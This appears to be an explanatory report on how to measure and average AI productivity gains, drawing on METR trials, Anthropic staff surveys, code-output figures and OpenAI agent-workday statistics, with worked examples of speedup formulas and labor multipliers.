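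The choice of average matters if AI makes task times less predictable. Suppose a task always takes 60 minutes by hand, but with AI it takes 15 minutes half the time and 150 minutes the other half. The geometric mean with AI is 47 minutes, a 21% saving. The ordinary average is 82.5 minutes, so over many such tasks an engineer would spend 38% more time than by hand.

The logarithmic average can also differ from the change in total hours when AI affects long and short tasks differently, because the regression gives a five-minute task the same weight as a two-day one. The table shows two invented sets of tasks in which this equal weighting changes the result.

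| Tasks | Average from logarithms | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Three one-hour tasks fall to 30 minutes, and one 20-hour task rises to 25 hours | 37% less time | 23 to 26.5 hours, 15% more |
| Nine one-hour tasks stay the same, and one 20-hour task falls to 2 hours | 21% less time | 29 to 11 hours, 62% less |

A manager who planned staffing from the logarithmic average would hire too few people in the first case and too many in the second.

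In METR's early-2025 trial, AI's effect varied between tasks. AI did not slow developers down on tasks where they had predicted savings of a third or more, and the slowdown was larger where they had predicted smaller savings. However, METR asked developers to submit tasks of at most two hours, or to split up longer ones, which limited how far a few long tasks could pull the total away from the average.

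The three best-known numbers from that trial are three different averages. The 24% saving developers forecast compares their average forecast times with and without AI, so long tasks count for more. The 20% saving they reported afterwards is the arithmetic mean of their individual estimates, weighted by the number of tasks each completed. The measured 19% increase was calculated from the logarithms of task times. The choice of average cannot explain the gap between a 20% saving and a 19% increase, since every estimator Becker and colleagues tried showed a slowdown, but it could easily explain smaller gaps between studies.

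### Averaging people

Speedups need to be averaged differently across people than across tasks, because a list of tasks is a fixed amount of work that takes less time with AI, whereas employees usually work fixed hours and produce more. If two engineers each wrote four pull requests a day without AI, and AI makes one of them five times as productive and doesn't help the other, their combined output rises from eight to 24. That is a 3x increase, the arithmetic mean of 1x and 5x. In general, each person's speedup is weighted by their output without AI. The calculation assumes that neither engineer has to wait for the other.

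This average would be easy to use if people's answers were accurate. But the answers are guesses, and with only a few of them, the mean and median can differ widely. For the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic asked 18 technical staff to spend more than two hours testing the model on their own work. Most were among its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. They then estimated how much the model raised their productivity. The median was 100%, or 2x, and the mean was 220%, or 3.2x.

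For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 staff and deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. Their uplift estimates ranged from 30% to 700% (speedups of 1.3x to 8x), with a median of 100% (2x) and a mean of 152% (2.52x).

The mean fell from 220% for Opus 4.5 to 152% for Opus 4.6, but this does not suggest that Opus 4.6 was less useful. Anthropic attributes the lower figures to surveying fewer heavy users. It made this change because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, although it also notes that people need experience with a model to judge it well.

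With only 16 respondents, a single answer can move the mean a long way. If only one person answered 700%, leaving that person out would lower the mean from 152% to about 115% but barely change the median. Some staff were also unsure what they were being asked. Five of the 16 said that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher or probably could within three months. When Anthropic contacted them, all five had been thinking of an easier or different test, or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic does not mention a similar check on the productivity estimates.

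The choice of average could have affected a safety decision. Anthropic set two conditions for ruling out that Opus 4.5 had reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. The first was that fewer than half of the participants believed the model could fully automate a junior researcher's job, and the second was that their median productivity estimate was below 3x. None of the 18 participants believed it could, and the median was 2x. The mean was 3.2x, which is above the limit, though Anthropic might have chosen a different limit for a mean.

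Anthropic did not publish the individual answers, so nobody outside can calculate the other means. An invented set of 16 answers that matches the published range, median and mean for Opus 4.6 shows how they might differ:

- one answer each of 30%, 70%, 80%, 300% and 700%
- three answers of 50%
- four answers of 100%
- two answers each of 150% and 200%

The median speedup is 2x, the harmonic mean 2.1x, the geometric mean 2.2x and the arithmetic mean 2.5x. If Anthropic had asked the same people what share of their time AI saved, averaged the answers and converted the result to a speedup, it would have got the harmonic mean, 2.1x, instead of 2.5x, even with no change in their opinions.

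The best average to use depends partly on how people make mistakes. METR, which reported medians for its survey of technical workers, suggests that the geometric mean might suit answers with multiplicative errors, meaning that people are as likely to double the truth as to halve it. Suppose AI makes two people twice as productive, but one reports 1x and the other 4x. The geometric mean recovers the true 2x, while the arithmetic mean gives 2.5x. An analyst can't tell from the answers alone whether they contain such errors or are accurate. If they are accurate, and the two people would have been equally productive without AI, their combined output has risen 2.5x and the geometric mean understates it.

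The geometric mean also has to be taken over speedup factors, not percentage increases. Answers of 30% and 700% correspond to factors of 1.3x and 8x, which have a geometric mean of 3.2x. The geometric mean of the percentages is 145%, or 2.45x, and a single answer of 0% would make that mean zero.

The median limits the influence of extreme answers, which makes it a sensible choice for small surveys. But it describes a typical respondent, so it would miss a real change if a few people became much more productive. It can also jump when answers cluster on round numbers. METR found that most of its survey results did not depend on how strictly it removed poor-quality responses, but the median of 3x for speed could change because it was close to a boundary between answers.

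Averaging does not correct an error that everyone shares. If all 16 people overestimate their productivity by 50%, the median and all three means are also 50% too high.

A survey average also gives every respondent equal weight, though members of a research team rarely contribute equally. For example, a team might consist of a lead researcher and five juniors, with the lead's work worth as much as the juniors' combined. If AI makes the lead 1.2x as productive and each junior 3x, the median is 3x and the plain mean is 2.7x, but weighting people by the value of their work without AI gives a mean of 2.1x. Surveying only heavy users can also overstate the average. If a tenth of a company's staff become 3x as productive, the rest become 1.3x as productive, and everyone's work is worth the same without AI, the company-wide mean is about 1.5x, half what a survey of the heavy users would show.

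METR thinks the choice of average is a smaller problem than working out the effect on AI progress as a whole from individual answers, which nobody knows how to do, whichever average they use.

Surveys need to use the same kind of average to be comparable. Anthropic's later poll about Claude Mythos Preview gave a geometric mean of around 4x. That is about 1.6 times the mean and twice the median for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic published no geometric mean for Opus 4.6, so the two polls can't be compared on the same average.

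### Which weights to report

The weight given to each task can change the average speedup more than the choice of mean does. Suppose the engineer spends a week fixing ten small bugs and building one feature. Each bug takes 30 minutes without AI and six minutes with it, a 5x speedup. The feature takes 15 hours without AI and 12 with it, a 1.25x speedup. If every task counts equally, the arithmetic mean is 4.7x and the harmonic mean is 3.9x. But the whole list takes 13 hours instead of 20, a 1.5x speedup.

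| Weight | Mean to use | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Harmonic | The change in total time, but only if all tasks take equally long without AI |
| Time without AI | Harmonic | How much faster people finish a given list, usually the old tasks |
| Time with AI | Arithmetic | How much longer the current work would take without AI |
| Value of each person's work without AI | Arithmetic | How much more a group produces, if its members work independently |

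An average speedup across one person's tasks can often be weighted by time instead of value. If she divides her time well, and doubling all her work would double its value, each kind of work has the same share of her time as of the value she produces. The two shares differ when people choose their tasks badly.

The right weights also depend on who will use the figure. John advises weighting each test program by the share of time it will take up in the user's own work, and the same approach suits uplift. A team that spends 80% of its time on documents and 20% on pull requests would get only a 1.11x speedup from the AI that gives the engineer 1.33x. Such a team can work out its own speedup from published hours with and without AI for each kind of task, but not from a single average.

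## From faster tasks to more output

The engineer used to spend half her day on pull requests and half on documents, and AI has made her twice as fast at pull requests. If every pull request needs a document to go with it, her output rises by a third. If her employer would be equally happy with a day of nothing but pull requests, she can stop writing documents and double her output. Other cases fall between these two, depending on the elasticity of substitution between documents and pull requests.

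### The formulas

Here, s is the share of the engineer's time that the faster work took before AI, β is the speedup factor on that work, and ε is the elasticity. In her case, s is 0.5 and β is 2.

If the kinds of work have to stay in fixed proportions, ε is 0 and:

output with AI / output without AI = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/β)

The work that AI doesn't help still takes 1 − s of the old time, and the rest shrinks to s/β. The engineer's old day now takes 0.5 + 0.25, or three quarters of a day, so her output rises 1.33x. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. Output can rise by at most a factor of 1/(1 − s). Even if pull requests took no time, the engineer could only double her output, because the documents would still take four hours.

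If people keep dividing their time in the same way after AI arrives, ε is 1 and:

output with AI / output without AI = β^s

For the engineer this is 2^0.5, or 1.41x. The general formula covers any other elasticity:

output with AI / output without AI = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1))

At an elasticity of 2, the engineer's output rises 1.5x. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the general formula would divide by zero, so β^s replaces it.

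Cunningham calculated the gain from a 5x speedup on 10% of a person's time. The result depends on the elasticity and on whether the 10% is the share of time before or after the person started using AI.

| Elasticity | How the two kinds of work combine | Gain if the task took 10% of her time before AI | Gain if it takes 10% of her time now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed proportions | 8.7% | 40% |
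| 0.5 | Each only partly replaces the other | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | Time shares stay constant | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | Each replaces the other fairly easily | 40% | 8.7% |
| Unlimited | Each replaces the other completely | 400% | No answer |

The 400% gain applies to someone who does only the faster task. Few jobs allow that, so the realistic range is narrower, though still wide at 8.7% to 40%. The elasticity matters much less when the speedup is small. For a 1.1x speedup on half of a person's time, Cunningham calculates gains of 4.8% to 5.0% for elasticities from 0 to 2.

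The gains in the last column move in the opposite direction because people have already adjusted. With fixed proportions, a task that takes 10% of her time now, at five times the speed, must have taken about 36% before, so AI has sped up a large part of her job. At an elasticity of 2, the same task took only about 2% of her time before, and most of what she now does with AI has replaced other work. An analyst who puts today's time share into a formula that requires the share before AI can be wrong by a factor of four or five.

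The elasticity can be calculated from the task's share of working time before and after the speedup. Suppose a task became five times faster and its share of the week rose from 10% to 20%. The ratio of time on that task to time on everything else rose from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. That factor equals β^(ε − 1), where β is the speedup and ε is the elasticity, so ε is about 1.5 and the gain in output is about 26%. The method works only if people divide their time sensibly and nothing else changed their work in the meantime.

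Cunningham also warns against assuming a constant elasticity when savings are large, because people may treat a task differently once it takes very little time. In notes attached to the same draft, he proposes asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI.

### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) applies the constant-shares formula to the whole US economy. Tamkin and McCrory had Claude estimate how long the work in each of 100,000 conversations would take with and without AI, and took the median for each task in the O*NET catalogue. Claude then estimated how people in each occupation divide their week, including 23% for writing and maintaining code among programmers.

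For each task, Tamkin and McCrory took the logarithm of the speedup and weighted it by the share of working time the task fills and by the occupation's share of all US wages. They counted no gain for tasks that did not appear in the conversations. The total is about 0.18 on the logarithmic scale. Spread over the ten years they allowed for everyone to adopt AI, it adds 1.8% a year to labor productivity, which would double its recent growth rate. The total roughly matches the 17% in METR's summary, which uses an 80% time saving on 11% of wage-weighted work.

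The choice of formula alone can move this result from 10% to 44%, and the time saving is just as uncertain. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge they can't see the time people spend checking and finishing the work after the conversation ends. Their average task would take about 90 minutes without AI, so an 80% saving leaves 18 minutes. If checking takes another 18 minutes, the speedup falls from 5x to 2.5x and the total gain from 0.18 to 0.10. They also list earlier randomized trials, which found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in one case a slowdown. At a 40% saving, the total would be under 6%.

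Claude's time estimates did fairly well when compared with records of 1,000 real software tasks. Their rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44, against 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and it overestimated more often overall. If it also tends to overestimate how long work takes without AI, the estimated speedup is too high.

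METR doubts that the 5x applies to whole catalogue entries, since people choose which work to bring to Claude. If AI sped up only half the time in those entries, the gain would be 0.055 × ln(5), or about 9%. Windfall Trust, a group that follows AI economics, finds METR's examples unconvincing. Its newsletter, *Brief #11*, argues that chatbots can do writing and translation from start to finish, and that O*NET tasks are already narrow enough.

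The evidence favors METR on this point. Tamkin and McCrory report an 87% saving on invoices, memos and similar documents, "at least for the type of documents Claude is asked to handle". Other documents in the same entry may therefore gain less, by an unknown amount. The 11% also leaves out anything people do with other companies' AI. The 17% is best read as the result of one set of assumptions, and it could be much too high or much too low.

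According to The Decoder, Anthropic cut its own forecast roughly in half in January 2026, in a report that also measured for the first time how often Claude succeeds at its tasks. Failures can greatly reduce the speedup. Suppose AI does an hour-long task in 12 minutes but fails one time in three, and the person then has to spend the full hour. The average time is 32 minutes, and the speedup is 1.9x instead of 5x. Claude fails more often on complex tasks, which also save the most time when it succeeds.

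### Anthropic's study of science

A second conversion starts from the share of work that AI could take over. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones, Lukas Althoff and colleagues, November 2026) analyzes 207,000 research sessions and includes scenarios for how much AI could speed up research.

Scientists could hand over 27% to 52% of the research hours in a new project, with a median of 38%, if they used current AI wherever it is capable, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese news report. Radar Digital's *Anthropic estimates AI could multiply scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) reports that the resulting output would be 1.41x in chemistry, 1.96x in computing and 2.02x in statistics.

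These results are close to what fixed proportions would give. If delegated work takes none of the scientist's time, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s), which is 1.37x when 27% of the hours are delegated, 1.61x for 38% and 2.08x for 52%. The constant-shares formula can't be used here because it gives infinite output when a task takes no time.

The Chinese headline claims both a three-day week and a sixteenfold rise in the world's research output. The three-day week comes from the median time saving, since 38% of five days is almost two days. A scientist could take that time off and produce as much as before, or work all five days and produce 1.6x as much, but not both.

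The sixteenfold figure comes from a different scenario, in which AI does every part of research that isn't physical. Radar Digital reports a gain of 15x to 16x for fields such as computing, mathematics and statistics, and 3x to 4x for laboratory sciences, with research budgets held constant. Under fixed proportions, a 15x gain means people still do just under 7% of the work. If they had to do 10%, the gain would be 10x, and at 13% it would be under 8x. Raising the estimate of what AI can't do by a few percentage points therefore cuts the gain by a third or a half.

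The data aren't precise enough to support a ceiling that depends on the last 7% of the work. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, the researchers classified sessions using SciNet, a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks that Althoff and a co-author built with a language model. SciNet also includes estimates of how long scientists spend on each task. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, the classifier chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time. Language models also rated how well AI can do each task. The broad patterns hold up when the researchers keep only the sessions that the classifier was confident about.

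The published gain for laboratory sciences, 3x to 4x, is higher than fixed proportions would allow. Scientists there spend about 40% of their time on physical work, which would cap the gain at 2.5x. A small amount of substitution would explain the difference, since an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.3 between physical and other work gives 3.1x to 3.7x. Lower pay for physical work would also explain it. If physical work takes 40% of the hours but only a quarter to a third of the wages, a fixed budget buys 3x to 4x as much research. However, the laboratory figures are probably too high, because the scenarios don't fully count the cost of equipment and materials, and AI planning an experiment doesn't lower the price of its reagents.

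Hermle and colleagues present the multipliers as scenarios that depend on assumptions, and no one has observed gains of this size. 新智元 nevertheless reports that Claude has already raised the output of statistical research to 2.02 times its former level. Scientists' current use of Claude is far from the scenarios. Data analysis made up 34% of research sessions in Claude's general interface, and writing another 32%. Generating ideas made up 4%, though scientists in an accompanying survey of 528 researchers ranked it as the most important activity for discovery.

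Delegated work also still takes some of a person's time. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of academic scientists who use ChatGPT, found that they asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. If delegated work still takes a fifth of the time it used to, handing over 38% of the hours raises output by 1.44x instead of 1.61x.

The time shares also cover only research. Anthropic's researchers left out teaching, reviewing and other duties, which SciNet estimates take up 63.4% of researchers' time. A professor whose research becomes twice as fast can publish twice as many papers in the same research hours. But if nothing else in her job gets faster, the work that used to fill her week takes only 18% less time, a speedup of 1.22x.

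### Counting output at different stages

An analyst can calculate a throughput multiplier by counting what people produced before and after they had AI, which seems to avoid the need for these formulas. But work passes through several stages before anyone benefits from it, and each stage has its own count. The table shows these counts for an invented team of ten software engineers.

| What the analyst counts each week | Without AI | With AI | Throughput multiplier |
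|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3x |
| Pull requests opened | 100 | 200 | 2x |
| Pull requests merged | 90 | 135 | 1.5x |
| Releases to customers | 4 | 5 | 1.25x |

All four multipliers are correct. AI writes longer code for the same change, so lines rise faster than pull requests. Colleagues can't review twice as many pull requests, so a queue builds up. Releases depend on testing and on customers being ready to install them, and AI has barely sped up either. Counting lines therefore gives a larger multiplier than counting releases, so companies and sceptics can each choose the measure that suits their case.

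Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found the same pattern in real data, where AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, programmers do more than twice as much coding for each release (2.8x the activity for 1.3x the releases). Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's account of the study, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

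Later stages are closer to what customers or employers value, but their counts also have problems. A count of releases treats a complete redesign and a corrected spelling mistake as equal, so it misses any gain from larger releases. Code that engineers write this month may not reach customers until next year, and until then the gap between the amount of code written and the number of releases partly reflects the delay. The number of pull requests also rises if engineers start splitting the same work into smaller ones.

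Throughput and time saved can also differ without any bottleneck. In Anthropic's August 2025 staff survey, employees reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task but producing considerably more. Measuring only the hours saved would have shown a small effect, although employees estimated that their overall productivity had risen by 50%.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's best-known throughput figure is the eightfold rise in merged code per contributor. Kwa used it to infer the gain in researchers' total output, assuming that AI helps them only with code. The result is a serial labor multiplier, which measures researchers' speed rather than the pace of research progress.

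The simplest version uses constant time shares. If researchers spend the same share of their time coding as before, code output rises by exactly the speedup on coding. With M for the rise in code output and s for the share of time spent coding before AI:

researcher output with AI / researcher output without AI = M^s

Kwa writes the share as β and the formula as M^β. If M is 8 and researchers spend half their time on code, the gain is 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

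Kwa then asked how much the answer would change if time shares had not stayed constant. The table shows what each elasticity of substitution between coding and other work would imply, given eight times as much code.

| Elasticity | Speedup on coding needed | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
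| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The gain barely changes because two effects offset each other. If code and other work can't easily replace each other, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times as much code would then have required an enormous speedup, which freed most of their coding time for other work. If code easily replaces other work, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough.

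With strictly fixed proportions, code could at most double, not rise eightfold, because the other half of the work would limit it. Kwa thinks researchers still spend more than 17% of their time coding and that the speedup is below 23x, which puts the elasticity at 0.5 or more.

The near-perfect balance is a coincidence of the number 8. For elasticities close to 1, Kwa gives the change in the logarithm of the gain as approximately:

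s × (1 − s) × (−ln M + (ln M)²/2) × (elasticity − 1)

The part containing M is zero when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4, and only 0.08 when M is 8. The elasticity matters more further from 7.4. In late 2025, when Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its earlier level, elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would have given a gain of 1.45x to 1.72x. If output doubles again to 16x, the same elasticities will give 3.2x to 4.9x. Kwa argues that code output is still a better starting point than an estimate of the coding speedup, because it reflects how people have changed their use of time.

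The share of time spent coding affects the estimated gain far more than the elasticity does. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people thought reasonable, and acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. If time shares stay constant, a coding share of 30% would give a gain of 1.9x, and 70% would give 4.3x. Anthropic could determine the share from records of how its researchers spent their time before they had AI.

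Some code is also easier to speed up. AI may write a throwaway script very quickly but help much less with code that controls a large training run, where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa modelled this by setting the speedup on high-stakes code to the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, the gain is between 2.66x and 2.33x. This is below 2.83x because many of the extra lines in the eightfold rise matter less.

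The remaining doubts concern whether a line of code still represents as much output as before, since AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI, and added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa calls the central estimate of 1.83x sketchy. If it applies to Anthropic, the real rise in code is about 4.4x, and accounting for the smaller speedup on high-stakes code lowers the gain to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

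Kwa doubts that wordier code accounts for much more than a factor of two in the increase. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that increase, and newer Claude models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones. But researchers who no longer have time to read their code may not notice if it becomes bloated.

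Barely useful code also lowers the estimated gain. Suppose nobody would have written half of today's code by hand, and each line of that half is worth a tenth as much as an ordinary line. The eightfold rise is then worth about 4.4 times the old output, and at a coding share of one half the gain is 2.1x. If the code is also 1.83 times as wordy, the real rise is 2.4x and the gain is about 1.55x. The general formula already allows for extra code being worth less than the first lines, so Kwa would deduct more only if people write more low-value code than the formula predicts, perhaps because they enjoy it.

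AI also helps with work other than code, which would raise the figure. If it makes researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything else, the constant-shares estimate rises from 2.83x to 3.22x. Weighing these points, Kwa puts the gain from coding agents at probably over 2x, with a central estimate of about 2.5x.

Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, finds a doubling for a single researcher plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush estimates the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x, and "then the argument falls apart". With half of researchers' time spent on code, 2.5x as much code gives a gain of only 1.6x. Kwa's conclusion is a personal view, and Claude has checked the mathematics but no second person has.

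Rush also questions which people the average covers. Anthropic counts anyone who has merged code in the past twelve months as a contributor. Suppose 40 of 100 contributors used to make only tiny changes and have since stopped. The average per contributor would rise by two thirds without anyone writing more, so an eightfold rise in the average would mean only a 4.8-fold rise among the people who still write code. Kwa thinks such a shift is possible but unlikely.

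## Expressing uplift as added workers

Kwa estimates that without AI, Anthropic's researchers would have to work about 2.5x faster to match what they produce now. A finance director might prefer to know how many times more researchers Anthropic would need to do the same, which is a larger multiple.

Redwood Research distinguishes four measures that people often confuse, each corresponding to a question for a manager. The table gives the answers for a team of engineers like the one in the running example. With AI, each engineer writes four documents and eight pull requests a day, and the AI writes all the pull request code.

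| Measure | Question for the manager | Answer for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labor multiplier | Without AI, how many times as fast would everyone have to do everything for the team to be as productive as it is now? | 1.41x |
| Parallel labor multiplier | Without AI, how many times as many people, with the same mix of skills and knowledge, would the team need? | 1.41x to 2x or more |
| Slowdown without AI | How many times as long would last week's work have taken without AI? | 1.5x |
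| Share of work done by AI | What share of last week's work did the AI do? | Half of the hours or two thirds of the items |

The serial multiplier equals the engineer's value uplift. If she worked without AI but 1.41 times as fast, she could write 5.66 documents and 5.66 pull requests, which are worth as much as her day's work with AI. The slowdown without AI equals her new-task uplift. The parallel multiplier depends on how well the team absorbs extra people.

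A commenter on Redwood Research's post calls the slowdown and the share relatively useless because both ignore how AI changes what work a company does. The commenter also criticizes the other two measures, since even very fast people would write less code by hand than people with AI do, and would do more of other kinds of work. The engineer's 5.66 pull requests instead of eight are an example. This does not make the serial multiplier wrong, because the manager only has to judge the two situations equally productive. But that judgment is harder when the manager has to imagine a team with a different mix of work.

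The manager also needs to know which uses of AI to imagine losing. AI companies use existing models to generate training data and to grade new models' answers. Without that help, staff might be unable to train a current model at any speed, and the multiplier would be enormous. To be useful, the question should cover only work that people would otherwise do themselves.

### Why faster workers are worth more than extra ones

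Extra people have to coordinate. Suppose each person on a team spends 15 minutes a day keeping up with each colleague. In a team of five, this takes an hour of each person's eight-hour day and leaves the team 35 hours a day for other work. In a team of ten, it takes two and a quarter hours each and leaves 57.5, so doubling the team multiplies output by 1.64. Doubling it again to 20 leaves 65 hours, which is only 13% more. Five people who did everything twice as fast, including talking to each other, would get 70 hours' worth of work done, more than the team of 20. Companies reduce the time spent coordinating by dividing people into smaller teams, but the teams still have to coordinate with each other.

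Some work can't be split. If a researcher plans five experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, a second researcher can't start on the later ones. If planning and interpreting each experiment takes a week, the series takes five weeks however many people join. A researcher who works twice as fast finishes in two and a half weeks, if she doesn't have to wait for the computers.

People working at the same time also duplicate each other's ideas. Suppose a field has 20 promising ideas, and each researcher independently picks one at random. Ten researchers will try about eight different ideas on average, and 20 researchers will try about 13. If the original ten work twice as fast and share their results halfway through, they can avoid repeating ideas from the first half and will try about 15. A manager could prevent duplication by assigning the ideas, but that also takes coordination.

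These losses are small for work that divides cleanly, such as answering separate customer complaints, where two people produce almost as much as one person working twice as fast. They arise even if the new staff already know the company's systems, as the parallel multiplier assumes. Real recruits need months to learn those systems, so a company that replaced its AI by hiring would need more people than the multiplier suggests.

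### Converting speed into headcount

A simple formula combines these effects:

research effort = speed × headcount^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among people. If λ is 1, twice the staff produce twice as much, and if it is 0.5, they produce only 1.41 times as much. To match a serial multiplier S, headcount therefore has to grow by a factor P for which P^λ = S, so:

parallel multiplier = S^(1/λ)

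At λ = 0.5, the engineer's 1.41x is equivalent to doubling the staff, and a serial multiplier of 4x is equivalent to having 16 times the staff. The table shows how much the conversion depends on λ.

| Serial multiplier | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41x (the running example) | 1.41x | 1.6x | 2x | 3.2x |
| 1.55x (Redwood Research's best guess for Anthropic) | 1.55x | 1.9x | 2.4x | 4.3x |
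| 2.5x (Kwa's central estimate) | 2.5x | 3.7x | 6.3x | 21x |
| 4x | 4x | 7.2x | 16x | 102x |

A small gain in speed converts to a similar number of added workers at any plausible λ, but the number for a large gain depends on which λ is used. Authors who report a large headcount figure should therefore state the λ they used, or show that they asked about headcount directly.

Economists use the same exponent in models of how research drives growth. Charles Jones included it in a 1995 model to allow for duplicated research, an effect known as "stepping on toes". Economists who compare companies' patents with their research spending often find that doubling the spending raises the number of patents by about 40%, which implies a λ of about 0.5. This is weak evidence about an AI laboratory, since research spending buys equipment as well as people, and patents differ enormously in value.

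Surveys could in principle provide another estimate of λ. In METR's survey of technical workers, the answers about copies of oneself were not clearly higher than those about months of work. Taken literally, these answers put λ near 1, but respondents may not have considered the effort of coordinating with their copies.

A single exponent may also be too simple. In the coordination example, λ is about 0.7 when the team grows from 5 to 10 people and below 0.2 when it grows from 10 to 20. The formula is most reliable for modest changes in headcount. No manager has seen a research group grow sixteenfold overnight with equally knowledgeable people, so "16 times the staff" is an extrapolation.

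### OpenAI's agent workdays

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that, as of mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. The figure measures how long the agents ran, though it resembles a headcount. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day. The count includes agents that other agents started, and several can run at once.

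*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that failed and abandoned work counts toward running time just as useful work does. Four agents might produce five usable experiments in 25 hours, or three usable ones and two dead ends, and the running time would be the same.

An hour of agent time can also replace much less or much more than an hour of human work. An agent that watches a training run for ten hours may replace only a few glances at a screen. In Anthropic's comparison of teams, Opus 4.7 spent less than ten minutes on tasks that had taken a team using Claude three hours.

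Suppose agents spend 15 of the 24.8 hours watching training runs, which a person could have done with one hour of checking. They spend the other 9.8 writing code, half of which the researcher discards. If each of the remaining 4.9 agent hours replaces two hours of human coding, and the researcher spends two hours supervising, the net gain is 8.8 hours, or 1.1 extra workdays. If each replaces ten hours, the gain is 48 hours, or six extra workdays. The same 3.1 agent workdays could therefore be worth far less or far more than 3.1 people.

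OpenAI's next report, in November, gave a higher figure with a different denominator. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each researcher runs 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. If researchers work five days a week, that is about eight agent workdays per human workday. Dividing 5.7 by August's 3.1 would therefore understate the growth, unless researchers also work at weekends.

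Elevenfold growth in running time does not mean elevenfold growth in useful work. By OpenAI's estimate, agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours only doubled between March and October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models. Researchers may also start more agents because starting one takes little effort, and the sixteenth agent probably adds less useful work than the first.

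### What OpenAI's researchers would trade

OpenAI's trade-off survey comes closer to measuring headcount. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team to keep the newest agents. If 60% of the team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply effective headcount by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Reading the 40% as a 1.4x multiplier would be the same mistake as reading a 40% time saving as a 1.4x speedup.

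At λ = 0.5, having 1.67 times the headcount is equivalent to everyone working 1.29 times as fast. That is well below the figures of 4x and more that Anthropic's staff have reported, although the two companies' researchers use different models and answered different questions.

The 1.67x figure depends on which colleagues the respondents imagined losing. Suppose a researcher on a team of ten imagined losing the four least productive people, who together do 20% of the work. Measured in workers of average ability, the uplift from the agents would then be 1/0.8, or 1.25x. The question is also about the respondent's own team, so it doesn't measure the effect of every team losing 40% of its people at once.

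If the team kept all its compute, each remaining researcher would have 1.67 times as much as before, which would partly offset the loss and make people willing to give up more colleagues. They would also give up more if they expected to run the agents their former colleagues had used. The median does not show how much people disagreed. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the number of respondents as 101.

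The question about compute offers a rough check on λ. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute for the same agents, so losing 40% of colleagues seems about as bad as losing 30% of compute. Redwood Research guesses that methods improve 0.45% faster with 1% more compute for experiments, and 0.55% faster if everyone works 1% faster. On those assumptions, 30% less compute slows progress by 15%, and losing 40% of staff has the same effect if λ is about 0.57. If compute mattered less (0.3%) and speed more (0.7%), which Redwood Research also finds somewhat plausible, λ would be 0.3. If the numbers were reversed (0.7% for compute and 0.3% for speed), λ would be above 1, meaning that adding people would help more than making them faster. The answers are compatible with a λ of 0.5 but do little to confirm it.

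### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Infobae explains that "leads" means the model can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured tasks ran without human involvement.

The 26% is a share of work, so it doesn't include a baseline without AI. To turn it into a multiplier, an analyst would need to know how much human time the AI-led work still takes and how much AI helps with the other 74%. The table assumes that the 26% is a share of the time the work would take without AI, and that AI-led work and other work stay in fixed proportions.

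| Human time still needed for the work Claude leads | Speedup on the other 74% | Serial multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.35x |
| Half of the old time | None | 1.15x |
| None | 2x | 2.7x |
| Half of the old time | 2x | 2x |

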